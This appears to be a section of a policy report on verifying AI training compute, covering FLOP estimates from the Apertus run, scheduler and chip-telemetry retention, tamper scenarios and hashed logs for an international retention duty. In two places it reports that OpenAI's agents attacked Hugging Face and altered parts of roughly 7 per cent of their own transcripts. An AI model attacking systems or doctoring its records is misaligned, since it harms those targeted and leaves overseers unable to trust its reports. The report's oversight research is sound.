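Apertus 70B is an open language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained on the centre's Alps supercomputer. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), contains enough detail to test these conversions:

- The model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens.
- The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.
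- At the larger size, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second.
- The team estimated the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the energy at 5 gigawatt-hours.

Several of these figures agree well. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7 per cent below the team's more detailed count. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), describing the run from the supercomputing centre's side in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, say it lasted roughly three months. Over 90 days, 6 million GPU-hours works out to an average of about 2,800 GPUs, which is within the stated range.

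The team's count is equivalent to about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each GPU, or 31 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵. An inspector who had assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have estimated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 28 per cent too high. That would be only just within the 30 per cent margin of error that European Commission guidelines allow developers, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers must also keep records of how they made their estimates, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, so an inspector might find the assumed utilisation in those records.

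The choice of GPU-hours figure causes a larger error. The 6 million figure leaves out time spent loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. The team estimates that, with overheads, a run like this would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Slurm records the whole time a job holds its chips, so the total in its database could be closer to the higher figure.

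| Method | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Team's count of operations | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8.8 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The last estimate is almost twice the team's count and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so an inspector who relied on it would wrongly presume that Apertus belongs in the most heavily regulated group. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimates from hardware usually need more assumptions.

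The 5 gigawatt-hour figure is not an independent check, because the team calculated it by assuming that 4,096 GPU modules each drew 560 watts for 90 days. At the same wattage, 6 million GPU-hours would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The 1.6 gigawatt-hour difference comes entirely from the number of GPU-hours used in each calculation, so it is not evidence of hidden work.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training Lucie 7B, another open model, on a French supercomputer used 574,564 H100 GPU-hours and about 2.3 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would have needed roughly 10²³ FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 5 per cent. An inspector who made the standard assumption of 40 per cent would have overestimated the FLOP by a factor of more than eight. The hours cover a whole training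 campaign, so they may include tests and failed attempts.

### Traces of the run at Alps

The Apertus team scheduled its jobs in a way that would help an inspector find them. Each job queued the next one, and a Slurm setting prevented jobs with the same name and user from running at the same time. An inspector who identified one job could search for others with the same name and user, then add up their GPU-hours. This search would be harder for the example run because its engineer changed the job's name after one week.

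Alps also tested its servers shortly before each job and collected the results centrally. If somebody deleted a job's row from the scheduler's database, the test results might still show that a large group of servers had been about to start work. But the same centre held both records, so the test results would protect better against accidental loss than against a determined administrator.

An inspector could also estimate the number of training tokens from a list of file sizes, without reading any of the text. Coles and colleagues write that the tokenized data sets occupied about 63 terabytes. At four bytes per token, this is 15.8 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion the team declared. But stored data can differ from what the model processed, because a program may skip some files or read others repeatedly. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next generation of models, cautions that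 its totals for audio data describe what the team prepared, not what was used in training.

An inspector with two consecutive checkpoints could run a more direct test by repeating the training between them. The Apertus program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At the largest batch size, those steps covered 4.2 billion tokens, so repeating them would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, less than 0.03 per cent of the main run.

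### How well real records match

Before combining records from different layers, an inspector has to align their timestamps. TX-Gaia's GPU readings, for example, are in US Eastern time, while its scheduler records are in Coordinated Universal Time. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* reports that researchers found this difference by comparing the start and end times of jobs.

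The same mistake could happen with the example run. Suppose its cluster is in the eastern United States and uses the same mixture of clocks. The two-hour pause on March 9 began at 9:30 in the GPU readings but at 13:30 in the scheduler's records. An inspector who missed the difference would see 10,000 GPUs working between 13:30 and 15:30 with no job assigned, which looks like 20,000 GPU-hours of undeclared work. Correcting the clocks by a fixed five hours would also give wrong times, because the United States moved to summer time on March 8, 2026. The difference was five hours when the run started and four by the time of the pause.

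The correction made the two sets of records agree in the median minute, but the share of TX-Gaia's allocated GPUs with readings could still fall to 86 per cent. On a cluster the size of the example, that would leave 1,400 allocated GPUs without readings. Gaps of that size lasting a few minutes would therefore be weak evidence of tampering, but if the same 1,400 GPUs had no readings for the whole 90 days, that would need an explanation.

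Power can also change while the scheduler's records stay the same. At TX-Gaia, changes in the number of allocated GPUs explained only 31 per cent of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from changes within running jobs. An inspector would therefore learn more by comparing average power with allocated GPUs over a day than by looking for a match every few minutes.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, found larger gaps in the trace from Alibaba's fleet. One part of the trace records how many GPU-hours each piece of work used, and another records when it was submitted, started and finished. Li extracted 77.83 million entries and could match only 47.1 per cent of them, covering 58.8 per cent of the GPU-hours, to records of scheduling delay.

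The matching improved abruptly around day 108 of the 185-day trace. Between days 110 and 184, all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 251.88 million matched. Li attributes the earlier problem to the data's coverage and does not infer that Alibaba changed its policy. A 90-day run could have fallen entirely within the poorly matched period, and an inspector who calculated one matching rate for all 185 days would not have noticed that the missing records were concentrated there.

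The Alibaba trace has no power readings, so Li estimated the fleet's electricity use from chip models, activity and assumptions about cooling. The central estimate averaged 55.8 megawatts, with a range from 45.7 to 69.1. That range spans 23 megawatts, more than the example run's entire 14-megawatt load. The trace also numbers its days without giving calendar dates, so an outsider with the electricity supplier's readings could not reliably match them to the trace without more information from Alibaba.

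Both data sets are public releases for research, and their owners may hold better records internally. But the data sets still show that matching records can take considerable work even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Eighteen months after the run

Suppose an inspector arrives on December 1, 2027, eighteen months after the example run ended. The table compares the records that would remain under the defaults and sample settings described earlier with those a careful operator could have kept. It covers both rented and company-owned clusters, so no single site would have every record.

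| Layer | Defaults and sample settings | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | All job rows if Slurm's accounting was on and nobody set a limit; only usage totals under the sample file | All job rows and scripts |
| Chip telemetry | Ten-minute values in Google's managed Prometheus; nothing in ordinary Prometheus, CloudWatch or Fleet Intelligence | Hourly averages of tensor activity, power and clock speed |
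| Server event logs | Depends on the space in each log | Copies on another system |
| Building power | Monthly averages in Fujitsu's software | Hourly averages |
| Training log | Still in the tracker unless someone deleted it | Log, configuration, code and software versions |
| Checkpoints | No common default | Two a week, an hour apart |
| Cloud bills | Invoices, and monthly totals on AWS if the customer turned them on | Hourly export |
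| Cloud audit logs | No entries for creating or deleting the servers | Copies of those entries |

On a cluster with Slurm's sample settings and an ordinary Prometheus setup, the last job rows would have disappeared on June 1, 2027, and the chip readings a year earlier. If the cluster tracked GPUs, the usage totals would remain, and an inspector could still use them to derive the upper bound of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

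The run would have needed average utilisation above 64 per cent to exceed a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be unusually high for training, so the inspector could reasonably judge a violation unlikely. But if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, which would run twice as fast, anything above 32 per cent would have been enough. The inspector would need the configuration file to check which format was used.

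On a company-owned cluster where nobody turned on Slurm's accounting, even the usage totals would be missing. At the site with a 20-megawatt connection, the monthly electricity figures would show about 30 gigawatt-hours more than usual over the three months, which would give the inspector only the wide range of estimates calculated earlier. On the 500-megawatt campus, the run might not be recognisable in the monthly total. Purchase records could still show that the company owned enough chips, but not how it had used them.

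The careful operator's records would support a much stronger conclusion. The inspector could get the GPU-hours from the job rows and an average tensor activity of 40 per cent from the chip readings. The configuration would show the number format and whether the program used recomputation. The inspector could then estimate the training compute, compare it with an estimate based on the model's size and training data, and repeat an hour of the run using a pair of checkpoints.

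Keeping these records would be fairly cheap. Hourly averages of 20 readings from each of the 10,000 GPUs amount to 432 million values, which would take up less than a gigabyte at Prometheus' usual storage rate. Storing 26 checkpoints for 18 months would cost about $196,000 at the price used earlier, less than half a per cent of the cost of the run.

Data can remain usable for much longer than 18 months. The TX-Gaia records date from February to October 2021, and researchers were still matching them in 2026. By then they had to work out the clock difference themselves. Operators should therefore also keep notes on time zones, server names and changes to the monitoring software, because the engineers who know these details may have left by the time an inspector asks.

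### Who could have changed the records

Surviving records can still be false. Their value depends partly on who could have changed them and whether anyone else has a copy.

| Record | Who could change it | Possible outside copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler database | Cluster operator | Usually none |
| Chip telemetry | Cluster operator | Nvidia, if the operator enrolled in its service |
| Building meters | Building operator or tenant | Landlord, if the tenant runs the cluster |
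| Billing meter | Electricity supplier | Grid operator |
| Training log | Developer, within the tracker's limits | Tracker vendor, if it hosts the log |
| Cloud invoices | Provider or customer, each in its own copy | The other party; banks hold the payments |
| Chip deliveries | Supplier or buyer, each in its own copy | The other party; shipping company |

Suppose the developer of the example run wants to make it look like a 30-day project. If the developer runs its own scheduler on rented chips, an administrator could delete the rows for the last 60 days. The remaining rows would add up to 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the upper bound would fall to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below a limit of 5 × 10²⁵. But the cloud provider would still have a bill for 21.6 million GPU-hours, and the electricity supplier for the site with a 20-megawatt connection would have three months of high readings.

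The administrator could not remove that conflict without help from the provider and the electricity supplier, so agreement among the three sets of records is stronger evidence than any one set. Matching details are more convincing than matching totals. For example, if the supplier's 15-minute readings fall at 9:30 on March 9 and recover at 11:30, and the scheduler shows no job between those times, someone who had invented the scheduler's records would have needed to know about the pause.

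Two records can also agree because one came from the other. Apertus's energy use was estimated from its GPU time, so comparing the two would only check the team's multiplication. Coles and colleagues' statement that the run used more than 6 million GPU-hours adds little independent support to the figure in *Apertus*, because the supercomputing centre contributed to both documents. An inspector should find out where each number came from before giving much weight to their agreement.

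Outside investigators may have to rely on records from the company they are investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers studying an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face used transcripts from OpenAI that missed a small fraction of the activity, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts.

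### When accurate records support a false account

A developer may be able to mislead an inspector without changing any numbers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could enforce limits on AI chips, describes a developer that owns its data center and claims to use 80 per cent of its computing for inference and 20 per cent for training, when the whole facility is training one model. If the example run's developer made this claim, it would declare only about 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The scheduler, purchase and electricity records could all be accurate and consistent, because none of them would show whether the chips were used for training or inference.

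The inspector would need records that differ between training and inference, such as fine-grained chip telemetry or the measurements of customers' requests described earlier. A loss curve from a process spanning all 10,000 GPUs would contradict the developer's account. But the developer would have a strong reason not to keep that curve, so its absence would not confirm the account.

The same study considers a developer that divides one large run into several and claims they are unrelated. The example run could become three 30-day runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP each. Each would comply with a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, although the undivided run would exceed it. Job names and gaps in the schedule would prove little, since a developer might well train three separate models one after another on the same cluster.

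Checkpoints would be better evidence of whether two runs were parts of a single run. They were if the second started from the parameters the first produced. An inspector could compare the first run's last checkpoint with the second run's earliest one, or check the second run's configuration for the name of the file it loaded. Without the checkpoints or the configuration, the inspector might know the total amount of computation to within a few per cent but not whether it produced one model or several.

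## Which gaps would an international retention duty have to fill?

Data centers can already produce most of the records that researchers would use to check an agreement on AI training. But operators delete some of these records too early, don't turn on the settings that would produce others, and rarely record which job produced which model. A few proposals also depend on records that would need new firmware or equipment.

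### What verification proposals would do with records

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that developers keep a training transcript, consisting of a run's data, settings and checkpoints, while the chips keep a separate record. At random times, a chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip and save a weight snapshot, a copy of the part of the model's weights (its parameters) held in the chip's memory. The chip would calculate the snapshot's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and either store the hash where only the firmware could write or send it to a server that the inspector trusts.

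An inspector could later read the hash from the chip and ask the developer for the matching snapshot and transcript. The inspector could then repeat short sections of the training to test whether the transcript was genuine.

The inspector would need to check only a small sample of chips. In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, so each chip in the example run would take about nine. If the operator owned 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for the run, an inspector who checked 23 at random would have a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. That chance would be the same a year later, provided the chips still held their hashes and the developer still had the transcript.

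This system would not cover every chip. Shavit notes that many older chips lack the security features it needs, and that firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves that problem.

Training transcripts could also form part of a chip-use registry, in which a data center operator records what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart rate several such mechanisms by how feasible they are and how long they would take to develop.

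| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of a run in a trusted data center | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

These ratings suggest that operators could start keeping the records well before inspectors had a secure way to check them. The retention period would then have to be at least as long as that delay. If the checking technology took five years to develop and operators kept transcripts for only two, inspectors could never check the runs from the first three years.

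Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three technical layers depend largely on new measurements, which old logs could not replace. Ordinary records would be more useful in interviews. An inspector could show an engineer the developer's account of a run and ask whether it matched their memory. This works best if the developer wrote the account at the time of the run.

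A later design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart also worked, assumes that the two governments do not trust each other's computers at all. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes it as a working draft. It has five steps:

1. A tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and calculates hashes of it.
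2. The operator and the inspector both receive the hashes and note when they arrived.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
5. Computers that different parties trust repeat the calculations, compare their results and release only a short answer in an agreed format.

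An operator who cannot produce the data for a chosen hash fails the test. If the operator produces the data but repeating the calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties investigate.

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, would not be enough to detect secret development, and wants evidence of each piece of work. Training is harder to cover than customer use because the network tap would have to surround the whole cluster (all 1,250 servers in the example run) or sample the much heavier traffic inside it.

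Neither design sets a fixed retention period, so a treaty would have to specify one. Under Shavit's design, developers would keep checkpoints until an inspector had examined them. Under Cankaya's, the operator would keep the data "for as long as needed".

### Needs compared with practice

The table compares these needs with the practices described earlier, which come mainly from software defaults and research clusters. Frontier developers may already keep more.

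| Record | Use in verification | Current practice | What a duty would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and chip purchases | Counting chips and rented hours | Companies keep many of them for years | Demand them as they are |
| Billing-meter readings | Checking total power | Period depends on local rules | Require longer retention in some places |
| Scheduler job rows | Chip-use registry | Slurm keeps them indefinitely, but only if accounting is on | Require the setting |
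| Job scripts | Chip-use registry | Off by default in Slurm | Require the setting |
| Chip power and utilisation | Telling training from other work | Often full detail for 15 days or less | Require longer retention |
| Tensor activity | Compute accounting | Available, but often not collected | Require the setting |
| Readings from chips with no job | Finding undeclared work | Some data sets omit them | Require the setting |
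| Settings, code and data order | Training transcript | Engineers keep much of it by habit | Require longer retention |
| Checkpoints | Repeating part of a run | Teams save many and keep few | Require longer retention of a selection |
| Link between job, servers and model | Connecting chip use to a model | No common record | Create it |
| Dated hashes held by an outsider | Detecting later changes | Not part of routine logging | Create them |
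| Weight snapshots | Shavit's chip inspections | Need new firmware | Create them |
| Hashes of network traffic | Cankaya's random tests | Need new equipment | Create them |

A rule that only banned deletion would therefore help with just four of the thirteen rows, the ones that need longer retention.

### Writing a duty that closes the gaps

A duty to keep "telemetry" would be too vague, because an operator could comply by keeping only hourly averages, which are too coarse for a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's. The duty would have to specify the readings, the interval between them, and how long operators must keep them in their original form.

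A retention duty would need a separate rule for idle and unscheduled chips. If an operator organises its telemetry by job, as at TX-Gaia, a chip running an undeclared program may have no entry. The rule could require operators to list every installed chip by serial number and record readings from each one, even when it has no work. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the power unit that feeds each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

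The missing record linking jobs to models would be easy to create. The scheduler lists work by job number, the rack meter records power by outlet, and the checkpoint folder has whatever name an engineer chose. Each time a training program started running or saved a checkpoint, it could write one line with the job number, the servers, the checkpoint it had loaded and the hash of the one it had saved. With hourly checkpoints, the example run would produce about 2,200 such lines. If the developer split the run into three and claimed the parts were unrelated, the first line of the second part would identify the last checkpoint of the first, unless the developer falsified it.

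Shavit proposes catching that falsification by requiring developers to start every run from random parameters generated by a known method from a short starting value. An inspector could then regenerate the parameters and check whether the run had started from scratch. Developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a treaty would need to let them declare this and count the earlier training too.

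The duty would have to cover pairs of checkpoints saved close together, along with the optimiser's averages. The developer should not choose which pairs to keep, since it could make sure the training between them looked innocent. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for customer data, in which the operator submits hashes and the inspector chooses from them without seeing the contents. Here, the developer would submit a hash of each checkpoint as it was saved, and the inspector would pick the pairs to keep a day or so later. The developer could then delete the rest.

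A few lines in the duty could cover clocks and formats by requiring operators to record all times in Coordinated Universal Time and to note any change of format. Cankaya lists the details needed to repeat a model's calculations exactly: the chip model, the exact parameters, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and the batch size. When a model is answering users, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as a single whole number.

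### What an archive would cost

Nine readings a second from each of 10,000 GPUs take up about 12 gigabytes a day, or 1 terabyte over 90 days, assuming 1.5 bytes per reading. The table compares this with other records from the example run, using the earlier storage price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month.

| Record | Size | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One hash an hour | 69 kilobytes | Under 1 cent |
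| Nine readings a second from every GPU | 1 terabyte | $31 |
| Two checkpoints a week, an hour apart | 364 terabytes | $10,900 |
| All weight snapshots, at 20 gigabytes each | 1,800 terabytes | $54,000 |
| A thousand full checkpoints | 14,000 terabytes | $420,000 |

Keeping the one-second telemetry from a $43.2 million run for five years would cost about $1,900. Even if staff time and backup copies made that a hundred times as expensive, it would be less than half a per cent of the cost of the run, so cost is a poor argument against keeping the telemetry. Keeping a thousand checkpoints for five years would cost about $25 million, more than half the cost of the run, so a duty to keep them all would be hard to justify.

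Storing the text that customers send to a model and receive from it also costs little compared with processing it. Baker and colleagues estimate that a month's storage adds on the order of 0.01 per cent. By the same calculation, a year's would add about 0.2 per cent. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping this text than cost.

Complete copies of network traffic are one gap. Cankaya cites a US government rule that required agencies to keep such copies for just 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four levels of logging. The White House budget office rescinded the rule in May 2026. Cankaya's design would therefore require operators either to store far more traffic than is usual or to make their systems reproduce it exactly.

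### What a hash proves after the file is gone

A hash is useful as evidence only if someone other than the operator holds a dated copy. Suppose the operator of the example cluster puts each hour's scheduler entries and chip readings into one file, then sends the file's hash to an international body. Over 90 days, that body would receive 2,160 hashes of 32 bytes each and learn almost nothing about the run. If an administrator later deleted the last 60 days of records to make the run look shorter, the operator would have no files to match 1,440 of the hashes.

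The operator could also include the previous hour's hash in each new file, creating a chain. Changing an old file would then change every later hash, so the latest hash would be enough to check the whole history. An operator who held the only copy of the hashes could recalculate the chain after changing a file, so someone else has to hold copies of some of them.

If a file is missing, its hash still shows that the operator committed to that particular file by a particular date, and that the file is now missing. If a copy turns up in an old backup or through a whistleblower, an inspector can use the hash to check that it is identical to the original. Without a copy, the hash cannot show how many GPUs the run used or what they did. It also cannot prove that the file was ever a real log, since an operator could submit the hash of anything.

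Almost any change to a file changes its hash, so ordinary maintenance can look like tampering. If an operator converts a log to a new format or replaces one-second readings with hourly averages, the hash no longer matches. Before deleting the one-second readings, the operator would need to submit a hash of the averages, so that an inspector could check the averages against the originals. Slurm's repair for runaway jobs would cause the same problem because it alters the end time of an existing row. Operators would have to add corrections as new entries instead of editing old ones.

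An inspector could recalculate every hash for a terabyte of telemetry. For a much larger archive, random checks would do. Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one bad file as:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of bad files)^(number of files checked)**

If 1 per cent of the files were missing or altered, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 0.1 per cent, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. These numbers do not depend on the size of the archive, so inspecting a very large operator need not take much more work than inspecting a small one.

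Shavit suggests that developers also submit a hash of the training data and settings before a run starts. The chips' snapshots would not exist yet, so developers could not invent a transcript to fit them. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data as it trains. The developer could instead submit hashes of the model's attempts as it generates them, but the inspector would have less assurance that the attempts were genuine.

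### Objections to keeping the records

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) identifies worry about trade secrets as one of the main reasons AI companies resist giving auditors access to their models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

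A duty to retain records does not by itself give anyone access to them. If the developer of the example run kept its configuration file for five more years, competitors would learn nothing from it. The risk comes when an inspector asks to see the file. To limit that risk, Shavit and Cankaya both propose running the inspector's checks on isolated computers that report only the result. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can withstand a determined government, so for now companies have good reason to treat retention and access separately and accept retention first.

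Privacy is a harder problem for some records than for others. Chip readings and meter data contain no customer's words. Prompts and some training data may contain medical details or other personal information, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storing them could conflict with data-protection rules. Some AI companies also promise certain customers that they will not retain their data. The study offers five ways to reduce the conflict:

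- Exempt customers who own only a small amount of data.
- Let customers store their own data and produce it on request.
- Keep the data for a short time, perhaps days.
- Encrypt it and store it securely, possibly in the customer's own country.
- Store only a random sample.

Data kept for only a few days would be of little use to an inspector who arrives eighteen months after a run. Random samples and customer-held copies suit a retention duty better, though a customer might lose its copy or refuse to cooperate. If an agreement limited only training, the simplest solution would be to exempt customers' prompts and answers and record only how much text the model processed. If a developer had to delete personal information from its training data, it could record the date, the legal reason and the hash of what it removed. An inspector could not repeat the affected part of the run exactly, but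 would know why.

An archive could also attract thieves. A stolen checkpoint is a working model, and one from early in development may lack the safety training that the developer added later. This is a strong argument against collecting checkpoints in one international store. Operators could instead keep them encrypted and offline on their own premises, while the international body held only the hashes. Stolen telemetry would be much less dangerous, although a rival would learn from it how large and efficient a cluster was.

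Even a hash can reveal what a file contains if the contents are easy to guess. A rival who suspected that a job had used 10,000 GPUs could hash likely scheduler entries and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, but must keep the number for the inspector, who needs it to check the hash.

The most serious objection is that operators write their own logs, so a government that wanted to cheat would write false ones. Dated hashes do not prevent this, because a false entry also has a valid hash. But they force the operator to commit to its false entries during the run, before it knows which tests an inspector will use or what an engineer might later reveal. Shavit makes a similar point about transcripts, noting that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

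The false story would also have to match the electricity supplier's readings and the chip deliveries, and the staff involved would have to support it. Baker and colleagues estimate that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. A government could control all of these sources, but making them agree would be much harder than deleting a database table a year later. Good logs from one data center still cannot rule out a secret one elsewhere. Shavit would address this by tracking advanced chips from the factory to their owners.

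### The nuclear comparison and the length of the duty

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for an AI inspection system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries' declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete. A retention duty would mostly help inspectors check correctness, because an undeclared data center would not hand over any records. Baker and colleagues report that IAEA inspectors read the logs of measuring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises, and they recommend the same approach for power meters in data centers. Inspectors could then use detailed telemetry without sending it abroad.

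The number of inspectors needed may also be comparable to the IAEA's. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could check enough chips worldwide to detect training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, while the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100 and all with the new firmware.

When records at a nuclear facility are ambiguous, inspectors commonly have the material there measured again, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question. Measuring chips after a training run would show that they exist but not what they had calculated, so AI inspectors would depend more heavily on old records. That is a reason to keep AI records at least as long as nuclear operators keep theirs.

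A single retention period for every record would be either too short or too expensive. Job rows, link records, settings and hashes take up so little space that operators could keep them for ten years, the period the EU's code already sets for model documentation. One-second telemetry is cheap enough to keep for at least five years, the upper end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate of how long it would take to develop a way to repeat parts of runs. Operators could keep the selected checkpoints for the same period, or delete them sooner once an inspector had repeated the training between them.

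### Suspending deletion first

An agreement could begin with an order to stop deleting records, before the parties settle the details of a permanent duty. Courts use similar orders to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The order would need no new equipment, and operators could do much of the work in a day by changing a few settings.

If such an order took effect on June 10, 2026, ten days after the example run ended, Slurm would still have every job row under the sample settings described earlier. An ordinary Prometheus database would have chip readings from about May 26 onward, covering only the last few days of the run. AWS's event history would go back to March 12, so the March 2 entries for the servers' creation would be gone. An order a month earlier would have saved those entries and another month of chip readings, while an order in September would have saved no chip readings from the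 run.

Some systems would need more than a change to the retention period. Operators would need to add storage where software also deletes data to save space, copy detailed readings out of CloudWatch before it averages them, and regularly copy server event logs that overwrite old entries.

The order should cover at most two checkpoints a week, saved an hour apart. If it covered every checkpoint, a developer might respond to the cost by saving them less often, which would leave the inspector with fewer to examine. The order should also exclude customers' prompts and the answers they receive, to avoid an early conflict with privacy law.

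Governments usually negotiate for months, so an operator with something to hide could delete its records before the retention order took effect, and nobody could distinguish this from routine deletion. Governments could reduce the risk by making the order take effect when they signed the agreement, rather than when their parliaments ratified it. On the first day, each operator could submit a list of the records it held, with their dates and hashes. An inspector who arrived a year later could then tell which records had disappeared after the order took effect and which were gone before it.
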